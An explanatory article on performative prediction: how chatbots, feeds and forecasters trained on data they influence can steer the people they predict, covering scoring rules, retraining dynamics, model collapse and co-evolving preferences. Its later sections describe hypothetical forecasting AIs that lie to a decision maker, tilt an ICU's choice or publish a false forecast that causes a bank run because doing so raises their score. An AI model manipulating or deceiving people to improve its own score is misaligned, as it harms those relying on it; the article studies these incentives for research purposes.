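# Feedback loops between text-predicting AI and the people it predicts

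## How a predictor's output can reach its own target

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, estimates which word will come next in a text. Social network feeds run on a related kind of predictor, which estimates what a person will click on. Both learn from records of what people wrote or did, and both show their output to many people. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) puts ChatGPT's audience at 800 million users a week. A feedback loop exists when the people who supply the records have been reading the output, because the predictor then has some influence over what it predicts. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction, meaning a prediction that changes the outcome it is about.

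Economists and linguists studied how predictions can change what they predict long before machine learning researchers did. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, the repayments grow, and the applicant defaults. A hospital model can instead prevent what it predicts. It flags a patient as likely to return, staff follow up, and the patient doesn't return. In both cases, someone has to act on the prediction before it has any effect. A published forecast can work more directly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI's election forecast that sways the election. A chatbot is more direct still, because it talks to the people whose words it predicts.

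### Scoring a prediction

The training of a language model begins with a large body of text and a single exercise. The model reads the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. (Real systems work with fragments of words, called tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.) The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the sentence is "She put the kettle on":

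| Text so far | Next word | Probability given | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | put | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| She put | the | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| She put the | kettle | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| She put the kettle | on | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The average penalty, here 2.41, is the prediction loss. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps to lower this average over a vast number of sentences.

Further training turns the text predictor into a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and the company rates them and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

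People cannot rate every response that such training generates, so developers build a substitute for them, the reward model. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, explain how Meta did this for the social chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. An annotator compares two responses and picks the more engaging one. The reward model gives each response a score *r*, and its own loss is

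−ln σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)),

where σ is a function that turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the annotator's choice scores two points higher than the alternative, the reward model has in effect given that choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. So the reward model is a predictor of people too, with the same logarithmic penalty; it predicts a choice where the language model predicts a word. Meta's engineers then had candidate models write several answers to each prompt, kept the top-scoring answer if it cleared a threshold, and trained the chatbot on the answers they had kept. Reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores came after that.

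A recommender does something similar with posts. According to the documentation X (2026) published with the code for its "For You" feed, a model uses a user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict the probability of fifteen possible reactions to each new post, including liking it, replying, clicking, and blocking its author. The feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of these probabilities, with positive weights for likes and shares and negative weights for blocks and reports.

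### When the data depend on the model

Supervised learning, which includes next-word prediction, usually assumes that the data come from a fixed source that the model's predictions cannot change. This is nearly true for a weather forecast but false for a chatbot in public use, where the data can depend on the model in several ways.

A chatbot that predicts its users' replies writes a message and assigns probabilities to the answers the user might give. When the user answers, the prediction loss depends on the probability the chatbot gave that answer. After a year of use, its users have written emails, essays and forum posts after talking to it, some containing its phrases and some pasted directly from it. The developers of the next model collect that text from the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four crawlable web pages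 contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 0.2 points a year before February 2023. These figures do not capture the subtler effect of months of reading a chatbot on what a person writes unaided. They also do not mean that any single model has much influence over its own future training data, because its traces mix with those of every other model and reach its developer again only in the next round of training.

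The loop through users' reactions is shorter. Meta logged millions of conversations with its characters, had annotators rate a selection, and developed fifteen versions of the model this way, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. It also trained models to predict what users would do, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a response. These models resemble the chatbot in the example, but they predict whether a reply will come rather than what it will say. The company's own tests suggest that data and model become closely tied. Reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations produced 10.6% more use per active user than the same training on prompts from earlier versions. Reward models also lost accuracy quickly. One picked the annotators' favourite 72.5% of the time on comparisons from its own training period, but only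 56 to 58% on those from the next three months, where chance is 50%. The drop may owe more to new kinds of responses than to any change in people, but in either case the source of the data had changed.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* attributes much of the model's earlier popularity to training on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day.

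A user's ordinary reply can serve as a training signal. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) compare the probability a model gives to each word of its answer before and after it reads the user's next message. In their illustration, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. Training then makes the superfluous words less likely. Training this way on 14,000 real conversations improved an eight-billion-parameter model on every benchmark they tried. But those conversations were with older models, so the model being trained could not have influenced the people in them. Kleine Buening and colleagues also note that developers typically discard such exchanges, though *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) finds that a growing amount of research gathers feedback after release.

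Developers can also close the loop without training on any user's reactions, by keeping whichever version does best. Meta tested each new version for a week on a random tenth or so of its traffic, comparing that group with users of the current version. Seven of the eight versions it released after launch raised engagement, increasing how regularly people used the characters by up to 8.8% and how much they used them by up to 19.4%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers made many candidates for the April 2025 update, and that people in the user trials preferred the winning version and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, though the company does track whether users return each day, week or month. Return rates still measure behaviour that the product can affect.

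### Better predictions or more predictable people

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can score better by improving its predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. They call such a change auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's input data that the system's own behaviour causes. The mix of users can change, as when a news outlet's inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. Individual users' interests can also change in response to what the feed supplies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a similar and better-known claim about algorithms that maximise clicks.

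A standard identity makes the two possibilities exact. Let *p* be the true probabilities of a user's possible replies and *q* the probabilities the chatbot assigns to them. Then

average loss = H(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*).

The term KL(*p*‖*q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the chatbot's prediction error and falls to zero when *q* equals *p*. The entropy H(*p*) is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. Better prediction can reduce the divergence but not the entropy, which is a property of the user.

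Suppose a chatbot ends a message with "What would you like to do next?", and four replies are equally likely. A poor version of the chatbot gives one reply a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, for an average loss of 1.82. A perfect version gives each 0.25 and gets 1.39, the lowest loss possible for that question. But if the chatbot ends with "Shall I go on?", and 95% of users answer yes, the lowest possible loss drops to 0.20. Changing the question reduces the loss by well over twice as much as learning to predict the answers to the old one perfectly. A closed question is no cause for concern, but a chatbot could also reduce its loss in ways that harm the user, for instance by getting a person into the habit of agreeing with it over some months.

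Users can become easier to predict as they become less engaged. A click predictor's log loss is at least 0.69 nats per post for a user who clicks on half of what a feed offers, compared with as little as 0.06 for a user who clicks on one post in a hundred. If developers judged a system on accuracy alone, it would do very well with an audience that had lost interest. But feeds rank posts by how probable a like or a share is, and Meta's trials measured use, so for these products the worry is influence that makes people click, reply and return.

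A score can also rise without the predictor understanding people better or changing them, because training can exploit a reward model's mistakes. Meta's twelfth version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic according to the reward model, well above the usual range. In the trial with real users, use per active user was 2.9% lower. Nie and colleagues attributed this to overfitting and afterwards treated very high reward-model scores as a warning. A rising score is therefore weak evidence of influence on people unless someone has also studied the people themselves.

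### Side effects and incentives

A chatbot with millions of users will change how some of them write, however it was trained. The change is a side effect if it would have happened even had it made their replies harder to predict. Other influence exists because it improved the model's score, which led the training updates or the developers to favour the versions that produced it. The distinction matters because this selection can strengthen an effect with each round and produce forms of it that nobody had thought of.

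Growth alone does not prove selection, though. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that their reward model scored, and the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They traced the rise to the conversation histories in the training prompts, whose style the chatbot imitated. This change was in the chatbot, but a trend in users' behaviour could mislead an observer in the same way.

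Krueger and colleagues provide terms for classifying such cases. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour. For any system that predicts people, we therefore need to ask whether influencing them would improve its score, whether training could teach it to influence them, and whether it does so once trained.

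Whether the example chatbot has an incentive to make people's replies easier to predict, and whether training reveals that incentive, depends on how the developers use the prediction score. If they train the chatbot once, on last year's transcripts, the incentive is absent because nothing it writes can alter those transcripts. If they retrain it every month on new conversations, the incentive is present because a message in March can make April's replies easier to predict. It may still be hidden, because each update only raises the probability of replies that have already come and gives the March message no credit for April's low loss. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls training consequence-invariant if nothing in it depends on what the model's outputs cause; a plainer term is consequence-blind. But if the developers use reinforcement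 learning to reward each message for low loss on the reply that follows, closed questions will get higher rewards than open ones, which reveals the incentive.

Selection between versions of a model can also reveal an incentive to influence users, even when the loss function is unchanged. Krueger and colleagues were particularly concerned with population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. A learner that has made its users more predictable will tend to be copied, even if no single update rewarded it for doing so. A company that tests several chatbots on separate groups of users and releases the winner is doing much the same thing by hand. It usually compares engagement, however, so its selection may reveal an incentive to influence users in ways that raise engagement.

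A system may not pursue a revealed incentive, either because the influence is too hard to learn or because an easier route to a better score crowds it out. This makes the evidence hard to interpret whether or not users change. If a chatbot's users stay the same, the model may have had too little capacity or training to find the influence that would have improved its score, and a stronger successor may find it. If the users do change, the chatbot may have changed them by accident. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the developers trained and chose the model as well as what happened to its users, and outsiders seldom know both.

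Influence is not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of collisions. When it works, drivers brake and the predicted collisions don't happen, as intended. They also distinguish removing an incentive to change people's preferences from rewarding a system for keeping those preferences the same. People change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing an argument or seeing new evidence, and a chatbot trained to prevent that would also be steering them.

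## The mathematics of retraining on data the model has changed

Social scientists disagreed for decades about whether a forecast can be correct if people react to it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that it cannot. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts his reasoning that an economic forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that invalidates it. The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in 1948. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for "a false definition of the situation" that leads to new behaviour, which makes it true. His example was a bank run, in which depositors who believe that a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

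In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied to pessimists about public forecasting that a forecaster can allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Suppose that 54% of voters would back a candidate if the published forecast were 50%, and that each point above 50% in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the candidate's vote. A forecast of 54% would then lead to a result of 54.8%, while a forecast of 55% would be correct.

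Let *R*(*p*) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast *p*. The forecast is correct if *R*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *R*. If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1 and *R* is continuous, *R* has at least one fixed point. This is because the difference *R*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 when *p* is 0 and at most 0 when *p* is 1, so by continuity it equals 0 at some *p* from 0 to 1.

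Finding that point is harder than proving that it exists because, as Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the forecaster must know the whole function *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. The point is also less certain to exist in richer models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of markets under uncertainty, a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera also considers groups in which everyone does what they expect the others to do, as in a bank run. In such groups, a public forecast can come true because people fully believe it, even when no correct private forecast was possible.

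### Stable and optimal models

The developers of a machine learning model do not know *R* either, and their model makes a different forecast for each person or item. But they can collect new data and train again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of this practice. In the paper, θ denotes a model's parameters and *D*(θ) the distribution of data that appears once the developers deploy that model. To retrain, they find the model with the lowest loss on *D*(θ), deploy it, collect the data it produces, and repeat. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has caused would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower loss on the data it caused.

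Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic fits a feed that shows sports posts and politics posts. Suppose that users click on 70% of sports posts when the model forecasts 50%, and that every ten points added to the forecast add two points to the click rate, because the feed shows promising posts more prominently. Politics posts are the mirror image, so the figures for sports are enough:

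| Model | Forecast | Actual click rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| Retrained once | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Retrained twice | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has a lower loss than the stable model, even though its forecast is off by nearly seven percentage points and the stable model's is exactly right. The average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)², where *p* is the true click rate and *q* is the forecast. The first term is the uncertainty in the users' behaviour and the second is the model's error, similar to the entropy and divergence terms in a language model's loss. The optimal model's exaggerated forecast pushes the click rate further from 50%, which lowers the first term by more than it raises the second. If the developers retrained the model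 on the resulting data, the next model would forecast 76.7% and the exaggeration would begin to shrink.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the difference by splitting the loss of a new model θ in two, where φ is the model now in use:

loss of θ on *D*(θ) = loss of θ on *D*(φ) + [loss of θ on *D*(θ) − loss of θ on *D*(φ)].

Reducing the first term is called learning, and reducing the bracketed term is called steering. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the first term by 0.0069 and lowers the second by 0.0111. Retraining minimises only the first term, because the data that θ would cause do not exist until someone deploys θ. The incentive to influence users is present but hidden, as with the chatbot retrained every month.

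Retraining is still not harmless, since it raised the click rate from 70% to 75% even though no step favoured a model for raising it. The developers could also search for the optimal model. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can check whether a model is stable using the data it produces, but to confirm that it is optimal they would have to know how every alternative performs on the data that alternative would produce. Some search methods therefore deploy variants and compare the results. Meta's trials of its chatbot characters were a crude search of this kind that compared engagement instead of prediction loss.

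### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under a condition on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The curvature γ measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and the smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. If

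ε < γ/β,

each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one. In the feed example the factor is 0.2, and the forecast's distance from 75% accordingly falls from 25 points to 5, then 1, then 0.2.

Retraining can fail when people respond abruptly to a forecast. In the example of the hospital model that flags patients likely to return, suppose that staff follow up every patient with a forecast of at least 50%, that follow-up always prevents a return, and that all other patients return. If the model forecasts 0% for everyone, everyone returns. The retrained model then forecasts 100% for everyone, and nobody returns. Retraining alternates between these two forecasts forever and is completely wrong each time, as in an example from Perdomo and colleagues. The optimal forecast is exactly 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25. Perdomo and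 colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions is missing. Without strong curvature, even a very small influence can cause endless oscillation.

Where the theorem's assumptions hold and the loss is not too sensitive to the data, stable and optimal models lie close together, and the maximum distance between them shrinks as ε does. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that a stable model can be far from optimal when these conditions fail. These results do not transfer directly to chatbots, because the loss of a large neural network lacks the required curvature and the basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, as if its users had no memory of earlier models. Later researchers have added memory, but their guarantees have usually still required the model's influence to be small.

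### Strong influence and a stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, drops that condition and makes a different assumption, that some part of people's behaviour does not depend on the model. His example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. Videos with a high predicted watch time get a prominent place, so people watch them longer. The actual average watch time is

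*a* × signal + *b* × prediction,

where the signal is something like the quality of the video, *a* is its weight, and *b* is the strength of the model's influence. The developers retrain by minimising squared error plus a penalty, *d* times the square of the prediction, which discourages large predictions. Setting the slope of this total to zero gives the next model:

new model = (*a* × signal + *b* × old model) / (1 + *d*).

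With a signal of 1 and a first model that predicts 0, the predictions develop as follows:

| Round | *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.8, *d* = 0 | *a* = 0.2, *b* = 1.2, *d* = 0 | *a* = 0.2, *b* = 1.2, *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 5.19 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 37.34 | 0.66 |
| Limit | 1.00 | none | 0.67 |

In the first column, people's independent behaviour directly supplies only a fifth of each round's response, yet the model settles at the full signal. Each round adds 0.2 and keeps 80% of the previous prediction, so the contributions add up to 0.2 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 1. The influence of the first model's prediction shrinks by 20% each round. In the second column, each round multiplies the previous model's predictions by 1.2, so they grow without limit. The penalty in the third column reduces this multiplier to 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, so the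 predictions converge, but to two thirds of the signal.

The general limit is *a*/(1 + *d* − *b*) times the signal, and it equals the signal in the first column only because *a* and *b* add up to one. With *a* = 0.4 and the same *b*, the model would settle at twice the signal, and its predictions would be accurate because visitors would watch for that long. Hardt therefore claims only that retraining recovers the direction of the signal, meaning the relative standing of the videos, which may be all a platform needs for ranking. He also proves that developers who rescale the model to a fixed size after every round will recover the direction for any positive *b*, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction.

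Convergence can be slow. Hardt closes with the example of a platform where display ranking accounts for 90% of a click and quality for 10%. The first model's influence would take 44 rounds to fall below 1%, which is more than three and a half years of monthly retraining.

The ranking result also requires the model's influence to be equally strong for every video. When influence varies, Hardt's extended formula gives each video a limit equal to its signal term divided by 1 + *d* − *b*, where *b* is specific to that video. With *a* = 0.2 and no penalty, a video of quality 1 with *b* = 0.5 settles at 0.4, while one of quality 0.5 with *b* = 0.9 settles at 1.0. The worse video ranks higher because its audience is easier to influence. Retraining still converges, and its predictions are still correct. This case seems more realistic than uniform influence for a system that predicts people, since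 openness to suggestion surely varies by user and topic.

The theorem also assumes that the response is a straight-line function of the prediction, although Hardt shows that some curved responses work if the loss function matches them. The mix of videos people see may change in any way, provided no video disappears altogether. Each round must minimize the loss exactly over all possible prediction rules, with unlimited data, although Hardt also proves a version for simpler models that learn from one example at a time.

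Real developers train on samples, and *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows how samples can mislead. A company might test a routing app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers' behaviour confirms the app's predictions and the wider population's behaviour contradicts them. The paper proves upper limits on the resulting error, which rise as the predictions change more people's behaviour. It applies these limits to German employment records, where a forecast of long-term unemployment can get a job seeker a place in a training programme. The more people an agency helps this way, the less reliably it can learn about the population from the data.

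Developers can use Hardt's formula to measure their own influence. In the first column, the model moves from 0 to 0.20 and then to 0.36. The second change is 0.8 times the first, and this ratio is *b*. Developers need only two rounds of retraining to find *b*, and from it they can calculate the signal and the stable model. The method fails if people are also changing for other reasons, because the ratio then reflects both causes.

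### Accurate forecasts and good outcomes

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon's results require people's response to change continuously with the forecast, but many institutions don't respond that way. Schools often give extra attention to students whose forecast chance of graduating falls below a fixed threshold, so a small change in the forecast can make a large difference to the student. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters don't need continuity if they can choose forecasts at random and accuracy is judged by calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the event happens in 30% of the cases with a forecast of 30%. Perdomo uses a stricter version that also requires forecasts to be right on average within groups chosen in advance.

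One method that achieves this takes the cases one at a time and keeps a running total of past errors, giving more weight to cases and forecasts that resemble the current one. If outcomes have tended to exceed forecasts even at the top of the scale, the next forecast is 1. If outcomes have tended to fall below forecasts even at the bottom, the next forecast is 0. Otherwise the method looks for the forecast that makes the total zero. With forecasts chosen this way, the next outcome won't reinforce an existing bias, whatever that outcome is. Each case produces one forecasting rule, and the finished predictor picks one of these rules at random for every new case. Its average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* cases, however people react to the forecasts.

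Perdomo then shows that a forecaster can be accurate in this sense and still predict badly. Imagine an event whose true probability is always one point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% is right on average and, as the gap between the two forecasts shrinks, passes every continuous test of calibration. But the squared error is 0.25, the same as for guessing a coin toss and close to the worst possible in this example. A forecaster who always says 0% is off by one point, because the event then happens 1% of the time, but has a squared error of 0.01, the lowest possible.

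Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer the data as well as forecast them, which follows if the only aim is a low loss. But suppose the event is graduating from school, and a forecast of 0% leads to 1% of students graduating while a forecast of 100% leads to 99% graduating. Both forecasts have a squared error of 0.01. Squared error, like other scoring rules that grade forecasts on accuracy alone, gives no reason here to prefer the second. Perdomo mentions that developers could choose a loss that favours particular outcomes, but they would then have to decide which outcomes people should have.

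### Training on model-written text

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on the output of earlier models, and treats the human-written part of the text as the stable signal. Let *P** be the probabilities with which people choose the next word in each context, and suppose that a share λ of every new training set comes from the current model. The model with the lowest prediction loss reproduces the mixture it learns from, so

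next model = (1 − λ) × *P** + λ × current model.

Each round multiplies the gap between the model and human writing by λ, the share of the text that is model-written. If that share is a quarter, the gap falls to about a thousandth of its original size in five rounds. If it is nine tenths, closing 90% of the gap takes 22 rounds. The gap still closes even if the human share shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite.

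With no human text, the formula implies that the model never changes. In 2024, papers by Shumailov and colleagues, Alemohammad and colleagues, and Dohmatob and colleagues reported worse results, which prompted the worry about "model collapse". According to Hardt's summary, a model repeatedly trained on generated text can lose parts of the original distribution or degenerate in other ways. The formula does not account for training sets being finite. Suppose a word has a probability of one in 10,000 and the model writes 10,000 words for its successor. There is a 37% chance that the word does not appear. If it does not, a successor that copies the word frequencies in that text will never use it, and neither will any later model.

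The prediction loss does not reveal this decline. A model's average loss on its own text is the entropy of that text, which falls as the writing becomes more repetitive. In Hardt's calculation, every model is performatively stable when there is no human data, and an optimal model writes the same text every time, with a loss of zero. Retraining does not inherently push a model towards that optimum, but rare words disappear by chance, which moves the model closer to it. Developers who watched only the loss on fresh model-written text would mistake the decline for progress.

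Other researchers answered that developers do not train on model output alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof by Bertrand and colleagues that retraining converges if little enough generated data enters each training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered developers who add new data to their old data instead of replacing it, which can also stabilise training. Hardt calculates that if each round adds *r* units of human text and *g* units of model text, the gap after *t* rounds is roughly proportional to *t* to the power −*r*/(*r* + *g*). After a hundred rounds, about 3% of the gap remains if three quarters of the added text is human, compared with about 63% if one tenth is. Keeping old data protects rare words from disappearing, but it also preserves the mistakes of early models.

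These replies make a sudden collapse look unlikely for developers who keep collecting human text, but they depend on *P** staying fixed. Text typed by a person is a stable signal only to the extent that the person would have written it without the model's influence. Suppose a quarter of the training text is model-written and people's own writing has moved a fifth of the way towards the model's. The model's true share is then 40%, and removing every AI-written page would still leave it at 20%. In Hardt's formula the model would still converge to *P**, but more slowly, because people's underlying habits don't change. If people keep the habits they pick up from the model, there is no fixed *P** for it to return to.

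### Preferences that change with the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a loop in which a model's output has a lasting effect on its users' taste. In each round, the model produces several candidates and a user chooses one, and is more likely to choose a candidate that suits their current taste. With two candidates, the probability of each choice is σ applied to the difference between their scores, where σ is the same function that Meta's reward model uses. The developers train the next model on the chosen candidates, with or without a fixed set of reference data. The users' taste then moves part of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

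For example, suppose 55% of a chatbot's replies are long and the rest are short, and users' tastes lean towards long replies by the same margin. Users choose between two replies each time, and their taste moves halfway towards the chatbot's output in every round. Without reference data, and with the sharpness of users' choices set to 1, long replies make up 80% of the output after ten rounds and more than 99% after twenty. If tastes had stayed fixed, the share after twenty rounds would have been 77%.

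Changing tastes can also alter which kind of reply wins. Suppose a chatbot starts with 80% long replies and users slightly prefer short ones, by 55 to 45. Short replies would eventually take over if tastes were fixed, but with changing tastes, users prefer long replies after a single round, and long replies take over. This example contradicts the claim in Wei and colleagues' introduction that any item with even a slight advantage under current preferences eventually dominates. They prove only that one item locks in if the model already produces mostly that item and users' tastes are already close to it.

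Training in this loop favours the replies that people liked at the time. The change in their taste is a side effect that no step rewards. But the next round of training uses choices that reflect the new taste, so the side effect lasts and grows. An analysis that looked only for influence that training rewards would miss it.

Reference data can prevent the lock-in. In the first example, if more than a fifth of the training data is reference replies, half of them long and half short, both the chatbot and its users return to an even split. With only a tenth, long replies settle at about 87%. Wei and colleagues prove more generally that a large enough share of reference data leads to the same outcome from every starting point. These results all depend on an assumption about how quickly real tastes follow a chatbot. The speed matters because tastes that hardly move act much like a stable signal.

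Wei and colleagues also provide an algorithm that chooses which reference data to use, and how much, to preserve a given level of diversity at the lowest cost. In their model, users' tastes end up matching the chatbot's average output, which depends on the reference data. Developers who choose this data to keep the loop stable therefore also choose what their users will come to like.

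## Why rewarding accuracy can reward steering

Retraining can change people even though no step rewards the model for changing them. But a forecaster has a direct reason to influence people if it chooses its forecast for the score it will earn after they react. The scores that statisticians use to encourage honest forecasting also reward this influence.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other report lowers the expected score. The log score and the quadratic (or Brier) score are both strictly proper. The log score is a language model's penalty with the sign reversed so that higher is better, and the quadratic score is squared error with the same reversal.

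Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and compare the log score with a simple score equal to the probability that the forecast gave to what happened:

| Reported chance of rain | Expected log score | Expected simple score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 100% | −∞ | 0.70 |

A forecaster who is 70% sure can expect the highest simple score by claiming certainty, but the highest log score by reporting 70%. The log score is guaranteed to favor honest forecasts only if the forecast doesn't affect the weather.

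### When the forecast can change the outcome

Even honest forecasters score better on more predictable events. Their expected log score is −0.69 for an event with a probability of 50% and −0.33 for one with a probability of 90%. This does no harm if they can't influence the event, but if they can, they can raise their expected score by pushing its probability towards 0 or 100%.

Every other strictly proper rule has the same problem. For any fixed forecast, the expected score is a weighted average of two numbers, so it is a straight-line function of the event's true probability. An honest forecaster's expected score is the highest value on any of these lines at that probability. The upper edge of the lines curves upwards, so its highest point is at a probability of 0 or 1. Some proper rules even favour a particular outcome. One gives a score of 2*p* − *p*² if the event happens and −*p*² if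 it doesn't, where *p* is the forecast. An honest forecaster of an event with probability *q* expects to score *q*², and so gains by making the event more likely, whatever it is.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) explains how this can mislead a decision maker, using an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). The decision maker chooses between two actions. The first leads to a good outcome 50% of the time, and the second 25%. An adviser forecasts the result of each action, the decision maker takes the one that looks better, and the adviser receives the log score of the forecast for the chosen action.

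If the adviser is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and the adviser expects ln 0.5 = −0.69. Now suppose the adviser claims that the first action has only a 20% chance of success. The decision maker takes the second action, for which the adviser's forecast was honest, and the expected score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The lie raised the adviser's score and halved the decision maker's chance of a good outcome. Nobody will discover the lie, because nobody takes the first action. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can prevent this when a single adviser informs a decision maker who always takes the action that looks best.

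Hudson also describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring forecast is 70%, because it is the closest a forecast can get to 90% without triggering the care. Asking for two forecasts, one with the care and one without, doesn't solve the problem. Deaths at a rate of 90% are more predictable than deaths at a rate of 20%, so the forecaster scores better by claiming that the care would raise the risk, which leads the hospital to withhold it.

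### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

In both of these examples, the forecast affects the outcome by triggering one decision or another. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that affect the outcome more gradually. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while the newspaper's readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The self-fulfilling forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining would move the forecast to 10% if it started below 60%, and to 90% if it started above.

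A forecast of about 97% has the best expected log score. It causes a run about 94% of the time and has an expected score of −0.25, compared with −0.33 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%. An AI that maximised its expected score would therefore publish a slightly false forecast that almost certainly brings down the bank, even though it could have honestly forecast 10%.

As in the sports feed example, exaggeration improves the score because it makes the outcome more certain while losing little accuracy. A tiny step away from an honest report barely reduces accuracy, but it changes the outcome's probability in proportion to the size of the step. A little exaggeration therefore always helps unless the forecast has no influence at that point or the outcome's probability is already where an honest forecast scores worst, which is 50% for a symmetric rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if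 the influence varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling, setting aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

How large the error gets depends partly on the strength of the influence. Let α be the number of points by which the outcome moves when the forecast moves by one point. For a yes-or-no question and the quadratic score, the best forecast below 100% and above 0% satisfies

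forecast − outcome = α × (forecast − 50%).

For the sports feed, where α was 0.2 and the optimal forecast was 83.3%, this gives 6.7 points. The error is at most half of α, or about 0.22 times α under the log score. In simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst cases reach this limit for α up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the largest errors shrink because the outcome follows the forecast so closely that even an extreme forecast nearly comes true.

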